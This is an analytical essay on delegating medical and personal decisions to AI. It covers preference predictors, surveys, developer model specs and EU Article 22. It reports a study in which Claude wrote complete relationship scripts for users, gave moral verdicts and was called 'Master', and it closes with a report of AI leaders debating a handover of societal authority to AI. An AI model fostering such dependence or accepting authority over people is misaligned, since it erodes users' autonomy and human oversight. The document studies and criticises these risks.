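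Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations (86.7%), but in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the recommendation. The recommendations matched participants' initial choices in only 56 cases (75%). Guessing the group's more common answer in each scenario, with no information about the individuals, would have matched 53. This comparison slightly favors guessing, which requires knowing the group's answers in advance, and the sample is tiny. Still, it suggests that most of the system's success came from how people generally answered each scenario, rather than from the information participants gave about themselves.

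Sim and colleagues think the system's detailed reasons may have helped people reflect. That may be right, since people often change their minds for good reasons. But the participants might also have given way to a fluent explanation, as some patients do with a confident doctor. It is fine for an adviser to change someone's mind, but if the system is supposed to represent her, her agreement afterwards is poor evidence that it knew what she wanted.

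Nine of the 15 participants also revised at least one of their stated preferences during the workshop. One said the unfolding story, unlike a multiple-choice form, showed how "minute nuances" could change a choice. If someone appoints an agent at 50 and never updates their preferences, the agent might therefore be working from badly outdated ones when the person is 80.

Participants had different ideas about what the system should become. Some wanted help working out their values, or a way to practise hard decisions. Others wanted a legal proxy that would defend their wishes if relatives disagreed, or a proxy whose decisions a human had to approve. Participants often moved between these ideas as they thought about trust and safeguards.

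### Preferences about how others decide

A man might want doctors to resuscitate him and still hate the idea of software predicting this. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2023) argues that such cases count against predictors. People have preferences about how others make decisions for them as well as about which treatment they get, so using an accurate prediction can still go against a patient's wishes. Mainz does not claim that this is enough to reject predictors altogether.

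An explicit appointment answers most of this objection, because the patient has said how she wants others to decide. It also avoids a circularity in Earp's proposal. The personalised predictor would also estimate the patient's preferences about the process, so her relatives would be relying on it to find out whether she would have wanted them to rely on it.

The appointment may still leave out things she cares about. She might accept a predictor that uses her health records but not one that reads her messages to her husband. Mainz was replying to E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler, who discuss an unconscious woman called Tilquin. She was not proud of where she was born and did not want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. The prediction has a 55% chance of being right if her surrogate leaves out her birthplace and a 75% chance if he includes it. Jardas, Wasserman and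 Wendler think that including it would better serve her autonomy, because autonomy concerns how her life goes and not what evidence other people use. But they accept that including it would go against her wishes, and that a surrogate may have to weigh one against the other. Tilquin could have spared him this dilemma by listing the data he could use, though the prediction would then be less accurate.

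Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler also answer critics who say that predictors treat people as if their demographic group determined their choices. They reply that a prediction needs only a correlation. Being born in the American Midwest may correlate with refusing aggressive treatment without causing the refusal or being anybody's reason for it. They also imagine a game show in which a woman wins a million dollars for her family if she correctly guesses which treatments her spouse would want. Most people in the spouse's position would want her to use whatever method worked best, even if it relied on facts they would never treat as reasons for their own choices.

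This is persuasive when the spouse cannot speak, because otherwise he would just tell her the answers. Another of their arguments depends even more directly on incapacity. They say that a predictor cannot take away a patient's power to make her own decisions if she has already lost it. The woman with breast cancer still has that power. If her surgeon ran a predictor without asking and operated based on the result, he would violate what Enoch calls her sovereignty, however accurate the program was. Appointing the predictor as her proxy does more than satisfy her preference about procedure, because without that appointment nobody may use the prediction to decide for her.

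### Prediction and self-determination

Marco Annoni, an ethicist at Italy's National Research Council, denies that acting on a prediction respects a patient's autonomy. As Earp and colleagues describe his argument, respect for autonomy requires "explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent". If it were enough to do what fits a patient's values, a doctor could justify secretly giving a competent patient a placebo by saying the patient would have approved. Annoni does think predictors could help relatives honour what was distinctive about the patient.

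Earp and colleagues reply that what respect for autonomy requires depends on the circumstances. Deceiving a competent patient undermines a choice he could make himself. When a patient is unconscious and cannot choose, following the values she held while competent respects her more than ignoring them. They add that Annoni's standard would rule out many accepted practices, including emergency treatment of unconscious people and advance directives, which can never cover every situation. This is a good defence of predictors for patients who have lost capacity, but in making it they also concede that Annoni is right about everyone else, since a prediction cannot replace the choice of someone who can choose.

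Appointing an AI predictor as proxy would meet most of Annoni's standard. The appointment is explicit, the patient makes it herself, and it actually takes place. But it is not specific, because she doesn't know which treatment the predictor will select. The same is true when a patient delegates to her surgeon. In both cases she exercises second-order autonomy by deciding who or what will choose her treatment.

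Funer and Hempeler draw on a distinction by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who thought that writing an advance directive is an act, much like giving permission, as well as evidence of what the patient would want. Appointing a predictor would likewise be the patient's own act, but each later prediction would still be only evidence about her. If the program predicted that she would refuse a ventilator, the hospital might have her authority to withhold it, but could not truthfully record that she had refused it.

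A predictor could also help her make the specific choices herself. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that the program draft an advance directive, which the person then corrects and approves while she is still competent. Her corrections would also show her how well it predicted her preferences. But she would have to think through a series of unpleasant decisions, which may be what she wanted to avoid. And if she came round to the program's view as readily as some of Sim's participants did, her approval would be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

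### When her records contain no answer

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents a dilemma for Earp's personalised predictor, usually abbreviated P4. Suppose a patient once emailed her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Her family can read the email, so they hardly need a model trained on it. If she never wrote anything of the kind, the model has little evidence to predict from.

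Marchegiani thinks the predictor can do harm in both cases. Fine-tuning strips away context, so a joke, an angry remark and a considered statement are all treated alike, with no record of when the patient wrote them or to whom. When there is no relevant text, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. It might, for instance, have picked up a correlation between refusing life support and a taste for Chinese takeaways and horror films. Its answer would then be a guess about people like her, which a personalised predictor was meant to avoid. Her relatives might not realise this, because the answer would be in her own style.

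Marchegiani would rather build a search tool. It would search the patient's records for passages relevant to the decision and quote them with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then decide how much weight to give them.

The dilemma is a little too simple, because useful evidence is often scattered. A hundred messages about a patient's church, her independence and her father's last months in hospital might each prove nothing but together suggest what she would want. Even with a search tool, her relatives would struggle to weigh them all. A model might do it better, but this is one of the things Earp and colleagues still have to test.

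A patient can give a program authority over her treatment without giving it any knowledge of what she wants, so appointing the predictor does not solve the problem. While she is competent, she could give it some of that knowledge by recording a long interview about illness, dependence and death, as Earp and colleagues suggest. Marchegiani points out that the Stanford researchers placed each transcript directly in the model's instructions, and doubts that this would work with years of emails and browsing history. A patient preparing a proxy could leave out most of those records.

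She could also decide that a guess based on similar people is good enough. Marchegiani objects partly because such guesses do not rest on the patient's own values. That objection is strong when the patient never agreed to the use of such guesses, but a competent woman may prefer a statistical guess to having her quarrelling children decide. She needs to understand that the AI may be guessing this way.

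The dilemma is harder to escape for someone who wants help with a decision today. If the woman with breast cancer knows what she wants, she can tell the surgeon. If she doesn't, her old message about her brother is more useful than a 70% probability, because she can judge whether she still means it. Marchegiani's search tool therefore seems better than a predictor for advice.

### What patients want from predictors

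*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people to imagine losing decision-making capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% would want a predictor of their preferences to play a part in treatment decisions, and 15.2% would not.

Most of that support was for using the predictor to advise relatives. According to Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, 54% of respondents wanted their families to receive the prediction, and another 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected. Only 7% wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objection. The respondents also assumed that the predictor would make decisions more accurate, which a patient today can't take for granted.

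Relatives seem to want a similar arrangement. Refolo and colleagues report that 21 of 26 people who had decided for someone else favoured predictors. The study, *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, has a subtitle that ends "I Should Decide How They Are Used". A patient in the 7% who gives a predictor the final say would therefore be wise to tell her family, who may otherwise expect to overrule it.

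People are much more favorable to AI that assists a doctor than to AI that decides alone. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries and found that 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care and 71.4% preferred hospitals and clinics that use it. Nine of the studies in *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* compared ways of using AI, and most patients in them preferred a doctor who used it as a tool. Some were willing to trust AI by itself, particularly where it was better at diagnosis. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* asked 21 members of American patient and family councils whether AI should make treatment decisions on its own. Their average answer was 1.38 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This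 group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white.

These broader surveys are mostly about AI as a medical expert. A patient could reject an AI meant to know more than her doctor but welcome one meant to predict what she would choose, or the reverse. Wendler's survey covered predictors, but only for people who had lost capacity, so it doesn't show how many competent patients would let one choose for them now.

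## What people already hand to AI assistants

Preference predictors are still mostly proposals, but anyone can already ask a general AI assistant what to do about their money, their marriage or their symptoms. Some researchers have asked people what they are willing to delegate, and others have studied what people request in real conversations.

### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before, conducted between April and July 2026. The researchers described 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from every area, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers about, say, travel and health. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none)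 to 4 (all of it).

People wanted AI to do the whole task in 15% of the 2,601 answers and none of it in 16%. They were keenest to delegate travel (average score 2.40) and communication (2.37), followed by learning (2.26), running a household (2.09) and personal finance (2.07). Work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative projects (1.93) scored lower. Mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51, with 32% of answers being "none", compared with 10% for travel.

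Physical health scored less than half a point below travel, but the medical tasks included jobs like suggesting possible diagnoses from symptoms. Someone could welcome that help without wanting AI to choose the treatment. Only 10.4% of answers about these tasks gave AI the entire job.

People wanted AI to do more if they trusted it, had already used it for the same task or expected to save money. They wanted it to do less if they worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling. After adjusting for the other factors, the researchers found no clear link between how much people wanted AI to do and how much a task affected their long-term well-being or identity. One might expect a link from Scanlon's account, since he thought people care most about choices that express who they are. But this is weak evidence against him, because the analysis also adjusted for the area of life,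 and many of the tasks were chores.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted AI to find appointment times but ask for approval before booking. But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision for a person. Far more asked for AI to help or advise (66%) or to carry out the task (48%), and about a quarter asked for both. Many respondents may have taken their veto for granted, as a patient who says "you decide" usually does, but their answers don't show this. The researchers asked this question only of people who wanted at least some AI involvement.

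The respondents were unusually familiar with AI. More than half used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI. They were also only imagining these tasks, and might feel differently after an AI agent made a mistake, such as booking the wrong flight.

### Letting AI advise and letting it act

People become more cautious when AI would act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. One recommended the option that best fitted the person's values and gave reasons that also fitted those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to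 the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

When people chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases. When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched both their reasons and their decision. They also rejected all three in 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf, compared with 12% of choices about whom to consult.

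A person can benefit from an adviser who disagrees with her because she still makes the decision, but an agent who disagrees may do something she would have stopped. The woman with breast cancer could sensibly ask an AI system which operation it would choose and still refuse to let it approve one in her name. But people picked an adviser to act for them in 62% of the choices that offered this, so most were not against delegating in principle.

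Park and colleagues did not offer a human adviser, but Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both to do each task. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.02 for AI alone, 3.41 for a human and 3.43 for a team. Trust in AI was lowest for mental health, at 2.49. These scores are about competence at a task, and a person can trust someone to do a job well without wanting them to decide whether it should be done.

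The members of American patient councils mentioned earlier were strongly against AI choosing treatments by itself. Wheeler and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, which found that people resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect their unique circumstances. That fear would be reasonable for a patient whose choice depends on a disabled brother she has not mentioned.

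### What 1.5 million conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of what people ask AI assistants for, based on an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk, and summarised what the user and Claude had done. The researchers then grouped similar summaries and had a model describe each group. The phrases in these descriptions illustrate how users wrote but are not exact quotations.

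The researchers call the three risks forms of "disempowerment potential". Reality distortion potential means that Claude might lead someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is following them. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user leaves moral questions to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives roughly these rates:

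| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the closest of these to saying "you decide". In a mild case, the user asks whether to send a message now but keeps control. In a moderate case, the user delegates some significant decisions and repeatedly asks what to do. In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. About one conversation in a hundred involved handing over something significant, but very few users seemed to be handing over decisions across many parts of their lives.

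Rates of risk differed widely between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The 8% figure does not necessarily conflict with the survey, in which people were least willing to give AI emotional tasks. It is a share of conversations about relationships, which were a small part of Claude's use. Those conversations would not include people who would never discuss their marriage with an AI system, although such people could give that view in the survey.

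The ratings are also approximate. The larger model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" is within one level even if a person would have said "mild". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Deferring to someone does not by itself make a person disempowered, and they note that adults sometimes willingly accept another's authority. Their definition is closer to what Enoch calls non-alienation than to what he calls sovereignty.

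A conversation seldom reveals what someone deeply values, so the researchers mostly measured whether it could disempower them. They say that an ordinary consultation with a doctor could also disempower a patient, because the doctor controls access to treatment and shapes how the patient understands her own health. Whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interests.

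A willing, considered delegation is therefore not disempowerment under the definition, but it can still add to the rates in the table. Suppose the woman with breast cancer spends a week thinking about who should choose, asks Claude to do it, and gets an answer that suits her life. The rating model might flag the conversation because she handed over a significant decision. It might give the same rating to a frightened woman who asked in a hurry and got an answer that ignored her brother. The rates don't measure how many users were harmed or how many thought carefully before delegating.

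By the study's definition, voluntarily ceding a decision is disempowering only if something else goes wrong. Anthropic blurs this distinction in its own summary by attributing disempowerment to people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and to Claude going along with them "rather than redirecting".

### Scripts and masters

The study found 13,172 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of action distortion. Most often, Claude wrote a complete script for something personal, and the user seemed to use it unchanged. In one group of conversations about romance, users came back for the next message 50 to 100 times or more. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before replying. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers, and medical decisions were less common.

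Users who ask an assistant for a script can hand over more than they intend. Someone who asks a friend to improve an apology is still apologising, but if the friend writes every message for weeks, the other person is getting to know the friend. Scanlon wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present himself for a similar reason.

Some users treated Claude as an authority. In the most extreme cases, they called it "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions and said it knew better than they did. The researchers found severe cases in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. More often, users in this category treated Claude as an expert or mentor, which in Garnett's terms is closer to following someone's judgement than to obeying their will. The category also included some role-play, and conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant.

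Another group depended on Claude for ordinary decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first. Some said they could not keep their lives organised without help. They resemble Schneider's exhausted patients more than people who think an expert would choose better. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved people whose other support had collapsed, so telling them to decide for themselves might leave them with no help.

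### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers suggest that this could reflect short-term preferences that work against people's longer-term interests, or "a robust human desire to defer".

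Users rated conversations with Claude below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that were not theirs. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and many immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and that they should have trusted their intuition. But people who had come to believe something false because of Claude still tended to rate the conversation highly, presumably because they did not know it was false.

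The lower ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Regret is also an imperfect sign that delegating was a mistake. A message may fail because the recipient had already decided to leave, and the sender may then blame whoever wrote it.

Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. The real figure is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell Claude. A better estimate would require interviewing users some weeks later.

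Moderate and severe risks became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, people had become more comfortable confiding in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, including when a user says "you decide". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version of its rules, says that models "should empower users to make their own best decisions". This fits a user who wants help choosing. If a user would rather not choose, it could mean that the model should encourage her to decide anyway, or that it should accept delegating as her own best decision, so supporters of mandatory autonomy and supporters of optional autonomy could both endorse it.

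OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) includes a chain of command for reconciling conflicting instructions. "You decide" is an instruction, so a model may have to follow it while still supporting the user's own decision-making. It could probably do both by recommending an option, giving its reasons and making clear that the user can reject the recommendation.

A company may profit when people rely on its product, much as a busy surgeon saves time when patients waive explanations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company intends to optimise for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on its site that does them no good, and lists human autonomy among the things the company values.

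OpenAI has separate measures for people who rely on its models emotionally. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and stated explicitly in the Model Spec that models should support and respect users' "real-world relationships". These measures would help someone who is replacing her friends with a chatbot, but they are less relevant to someone who has plenty of friends and asks the chatbot to choose which operation she should have.

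An August 2026 update may matter more to a woman who asks for the larger operation because she thinks it gives her a better chance of survival. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Her belief is a false premise, and correcting it might make her want to decide after all.

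Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which the company calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". The company also warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The scripts and moral verdicts in the December 2025 conversations show how readily Claude could take over personal decisions when users asked.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training discourages this. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a model to take over, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 responses to each. They then picked the best responses using a preference model, which scores responses and helps to train AI assistants. This selection made little difference to how many responses were disempowering, so the scoring seemed neither to encourage Claude to take over nor to stop it.

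In this test, when a user left a value judgement to Claude, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but refusing, referring the user back to her own values or asking for her consent did not. The grading was unreliable, and the same advice sometimes received a different verdict because Claude had added a phrase such as "but you know best".

A model that avoided every direct answer would be stricter than British doctors, who may recommend a treatment to a patient who wants them to decide. It would come close to imposing mandatory autonomy on people who had asked someone else to decide. Asking for consent counts as acceptable, so a model could instead ask the woman with breast cancer whether she really wants it to choose, find out what matters to her at home, and then name an operation that she can accept or refuse.

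## Whether the case for deferring to doctors extends to AI

A model that names an operation for the woman with breast cancer does roughly what her surgeon does when he recommends one. If she may rely on him, it seems that she may rely on the model too. The argument has four steps:

1. A competent person may leave a medical decision to an expert she trusts, as long as she can take it back.
2. An AI system can be as reliable as that expert, and she can dismiss it as easily.
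3. No other difference between them affects whether she may rely on them.
4. So she may leave decisions to an AI system.

Most objections are to the third step, which is easy to leave out. The argument also can't justify relying on AI more than on doctors. A British surgeon still needs his patient's consent to a specific operation, so the comparison supports following an AI system's recommendation more than letting the system consent to treatment on her behalf.

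A separate difficulty with the second step is that AI systems usually give no warning when they are likely to fail, as *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out. Radiologists can pause a scan when they see that a patient has stopped holding her breath, but someone using an AI system often knows only its overall accuracy. A surgeon can also be wrong without his patient noticing, but he may realise that her case is unusual and consult a colleague. That makes him safer to follow than an equally accurate system that never indicates uncertainty. The patient can get some of the same protection by discussing the AI's answer with her surgeon before she acts on it.

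### Professional duties and moral weight

If a surgeon gives careless advice, his patient can sue him and his regulator can stop him practising. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that an AI system is under control only if someone can notice when it goes badly wrong, object, shut it down and undo what it did, and "has something to lose by not doing so". McKee is writing about companies and their supervisors, but having something to lose also helps explain why patients trust surgeons, whereas an AI system has no career at stake.

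However, people may also delegate to someone who has no professional duties and whom no regulator can discipline, as the widow did when she said "ask my son." Lawmakers could also make AI companies liable for bad advice. The lack of professional duties is a good reason to be careful with an AI system, but it does not show that relying on one is wrong.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka raises an objection that would remain even if experts agreed with everything an AI decided. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, she thinks the person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for their life. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and considers it part of respecting someone as a person. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes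 cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

Susienka's main examples are people whose roles give them duties to others, such as doctors and judges. Suppose the surgeon hears "you decide", asks an AI system in his office and reports its answer as his own. The operation might suit his patient perfectly, but she trusted him to think about her life and he didn't. Susienka's argument explains what is wrong with this, but it is less clear what is wrong if the patient asks the system herself. She knows that no doctor is considering her case, and she can presumably decline to use a right to a human decision.

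Susienka also thinks people lose some dignity when they stop taking responsibility for themselves. This could apply to a patient who defers to a chatbot, but then it also seems to count against trusting a surgeon. One possible difference is that the surgeon takes on the responsibility the patient gives up. A chatbot cannot share the blame, which would matter a good deal to a patient who delegates because she is afraid of blaming herself.

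### Handing over too much to take back

A surgeon makes decisions about a patient's operation, while an AI assistant will also answer questions about which job to take and whom to marry. In late 2024, a joke spread online about "Claude Boys", teenagers who constantly ask Claude what to do. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, hundreds of people then adopted the identity.

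A defender of AI delegation can reply that users decide how much to ask, and that the woman with breast cancer could ask only about her operation. But people make each request separately and may never consider how much they have delegated in total. McKee thinks organisations give away control "one delegation at a time", and individuals could do the same. Someone who would never agree to let an AI run her life might gradually end up close to that. Kuflik's condition that people check on their delegates therefore needs to cover how much they have handed over as well as how well it is going.

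By then she may also be worse at deciding. Buijsman and colleagues review evidence of deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. Financial professionals reported that they knew less about their customers as they relied more on AI, and were less able to work without AI. Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. In another study, an AI tool helped students give better feedback on one another's work, but their comments became shorter and vaguer when researchers took it away.

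Buijsman and colleagues do not think every lost skill matters. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may still produce better programs with AI than she did without it. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and control their own values.

The woman with breast cancer has no surgical skill to lose, and choosing one operation would give her little practice in choosing others. After years of delegating, though, she might become worse at knowing what she wants or noticing when advice does not fit her life. Studies of workers and students provide only indirect evidence of this. The finding about doctors raises a different problem, because a patient can easily dismiss an adviser only while she has another to turn to. If doctors come to doubt their own judgement, a patient who dismisses her AI may find that her doctor relies on one too.

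### Companies that profit from reliance

Surgeons can profit from the operations they recommend, but an AI company may profit whenever a customer returns with another decision, and it can also influence whether she wants to decide for herself. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots remember personal details and speak warmly, which leads users to experience the exchange as a relationship. It warns that decisions can then "migrate to the system", and that help meant to comfort someone can make her more dependent. Brendan McCord, who makes the Cosmos Institute's case against "AI deference", asks how anyone could tell whether satisfied users are better off if the system has shaped what they want.

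Doctors shape their patients' wishes too. Some patients defer because they have learned to over years of appointments, and Rothman worried that insurers were influencing the doctors whom patients trusted. But a surgeon may see a patient for only a few hours, while the patient can talk to a chatbot every day. She could test her wish to delegate by going without the chatbot for a month, or by asking a rival company's system and seeing whether she trusts it as readily.

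Xu and colleagues list delegating important choices among the signs that a user's autonomy may be at risk. They also warn that labelling people as vulnerable can become an excuse for overriding what they say they need. A company that refused to recommend anything to users who seemed dependent could easily make this mistake. Since the worry is about the company's motives, restricting how companies encourage reliance would be fairer than restricting what their customers may ask.

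The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus proposes a different kind of assistant in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (2025). He thinks that without AI, people may have too many complicated choices to act effectively, which he calls losing agency. But if they use it, they may lose autonomy, because the priorities that guide their lives will increasingly come from its designers. He calls this "autocomplete for life", a phrase he credits to McCord. Ordinary nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, affect one choice at a time, but an AI system could nudge people in almost everything they do.

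Koralus wants AI to work more like Socrates, who questioned people to help them think. Such a system would ask useful questions, keep the complexity manageable and leave the judgement to the user. It might ask the woman with breast cancer whether anyone at home depends on her, and so learn about her brother before radiotherapy came up.

Koralus himself cites research that found no remaining evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. He uses this finding to dispute the claim that nudges are inevitable, but the finding also makes AI nudging less frightening, unless AI steers people much better than forms and warning labels do. It may well do so, since it can adapt to each person's replies.

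His proposal would also suit some people better than others. A patient who lacks confidence might discover that she has a view after all. The questions would tire an exhausted patient, and if the system never gave recommendations, she would face a mild form of mandatory autonomy. The system could avoid this by asking a few questions and then giving a recommendation to anyone who still wanted one.

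### When everyone asks the same system

Suppose a thousand women with early breast cancer each ask their own surgeon which operation to have. Some surgeons favour removing the breast and others favour keeping it, so their biases partly cancel out. If all the women ask one AI system with a slight bias, its mistakes will all go the same way. McCord thinks a society becomes fragile when too many people follow the same decision rule, because people learn collectively by trying different things and sometimes failing. Koralus has a similar worry about centralised AI.

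But doctors also follow common guidelines, and researchers may find it easier to detect and correct one widespread bias than a thousand different ones. A system that asked about each woman's life could also give different women different answers. Even if a widespread bias is a serious danger, one woman's choice hardly affects it. The danger gives governments a reason to keep several independent systems available, but it gives her almost no reason to choose her own operation.

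### Preferring good results to choosing

McCord considers four arguments for AI deference, which he defines as letting a system make the judgement rather than using it as a tool. The arguments are that people neglect large-scale problems, are confused about morality, fail to coordinate, and often fail to get what they themselves want. The first three are mostly about the common good and could support imposing AI decisions on people who object. The fourth fits someone who chooses to delegate. Its defenders say that if she is healthier and happier when an AI decides, it would be a mistake to value the process of choosing above that result.

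McCord replies that "life is not an outcome". He argues that people develop by struggling with decisions and learning from their mistakes, so even perfect results would leave them undeveloped if someone else made all their choices. Like Scanlon, he thinks many choices matter because they express who a person is and whom they care about. He considers "the freedom to choose badly" part of what makes choice meaningful.

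McCord's argument is convincing about a life in which an AI makes every choice, but much less convincing about a single operation. The woman with breast cancer may develop more by spending her energy on caring for her brother than on comparing treatments. The freedom to make bad choices should also include bad choices about delegating. Adults often care more about getting a good result than about producing it themselves, which is one reason they hire accountants. McCord could answer that people do not learn from decisions they never made, although they may still learn whom to trust. His argument is strongest for adolescents, whom he discusses, because they are still learning to judge for themselves.

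### An expert or a ruler

Garnett distinguished trusting someone's judgement from treating that person's wishes as a weighty reason in themselves. Someone who asks an AI system which operation would suit her is normally trusting its judgement. She isn't trying to please the system, so it doesn't matter whether it wants anything. The users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission were closer to treating its wishes as a reason, even if Claude had no will for them to obey.

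The company behind the system does have aims, however. Suppose it has secretly trained the system to give whichever answers keep users coming back. The woman who follows the advice is not obeying the company, since she doesn't know what it wants, but its aims still help determine which operation she has. Similarly, Garnett's patient trusted his doctor's expertise without knowing that the doctor wished him harm. The company's aims therefore affect whether she is right to trust the system and who is really directing her choice, even though they do not change her attitude.

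In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) thinks people would lose their autonomy even to an AI that acted in humanity's best interests. He compares its rule to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot manage their own affairs. He also holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and cites the American slave owners who defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy.

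These comparisons fit badly while people can still ignore the AI, since slaves could not leave and people under conservatorship cannot simply dismiss their guardians. But Krook also predicts that institutions will resist human decisions once AI makes better ones. An insurer might, for example, pay only for the operation its system recommended, which would take the decision away from a patient who had never delegated it.

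### Consent under Article 22

European law already limits what people give up when they consent to automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A typical example is software that refuses a loan application without a person reviewing it. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents.

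Even if she consents, the organisation must let her have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The same applies to decisions that are necessary for a contract. Organisations may use sensitive information such as health data for these decisions only if they have suitable safeguards and either her explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest set out in law.

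A person can therefore agree to let software decide first without losing the right to involve a human afterwards. This is a sensible compromise between Susienka's right to a human decision and the view that adults may delegate as they like. It works only if the human can change the result in practice. A loan officer who has forgotten how to assess applications unaided will probably just confirm the software's decision.

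Article 22 covers organisations that make decisions about people, so it does little to protect someone who consults a chatbot at home. If the woman with breast cancer tells her surgeon what the chatbot chose, he will treat it as her own decision. She can still change her mind, but Article 22 does not give her the right to have a person at the AI company hear her objections. It also does not replace the rules on medical consent, so a hospital's software could not authorise her operation just because she had agreed to automated decisions.

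### Giving away other people's decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a much larger transfer of authority, from people to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Supporters of this view argue, for example, that people should drive far less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

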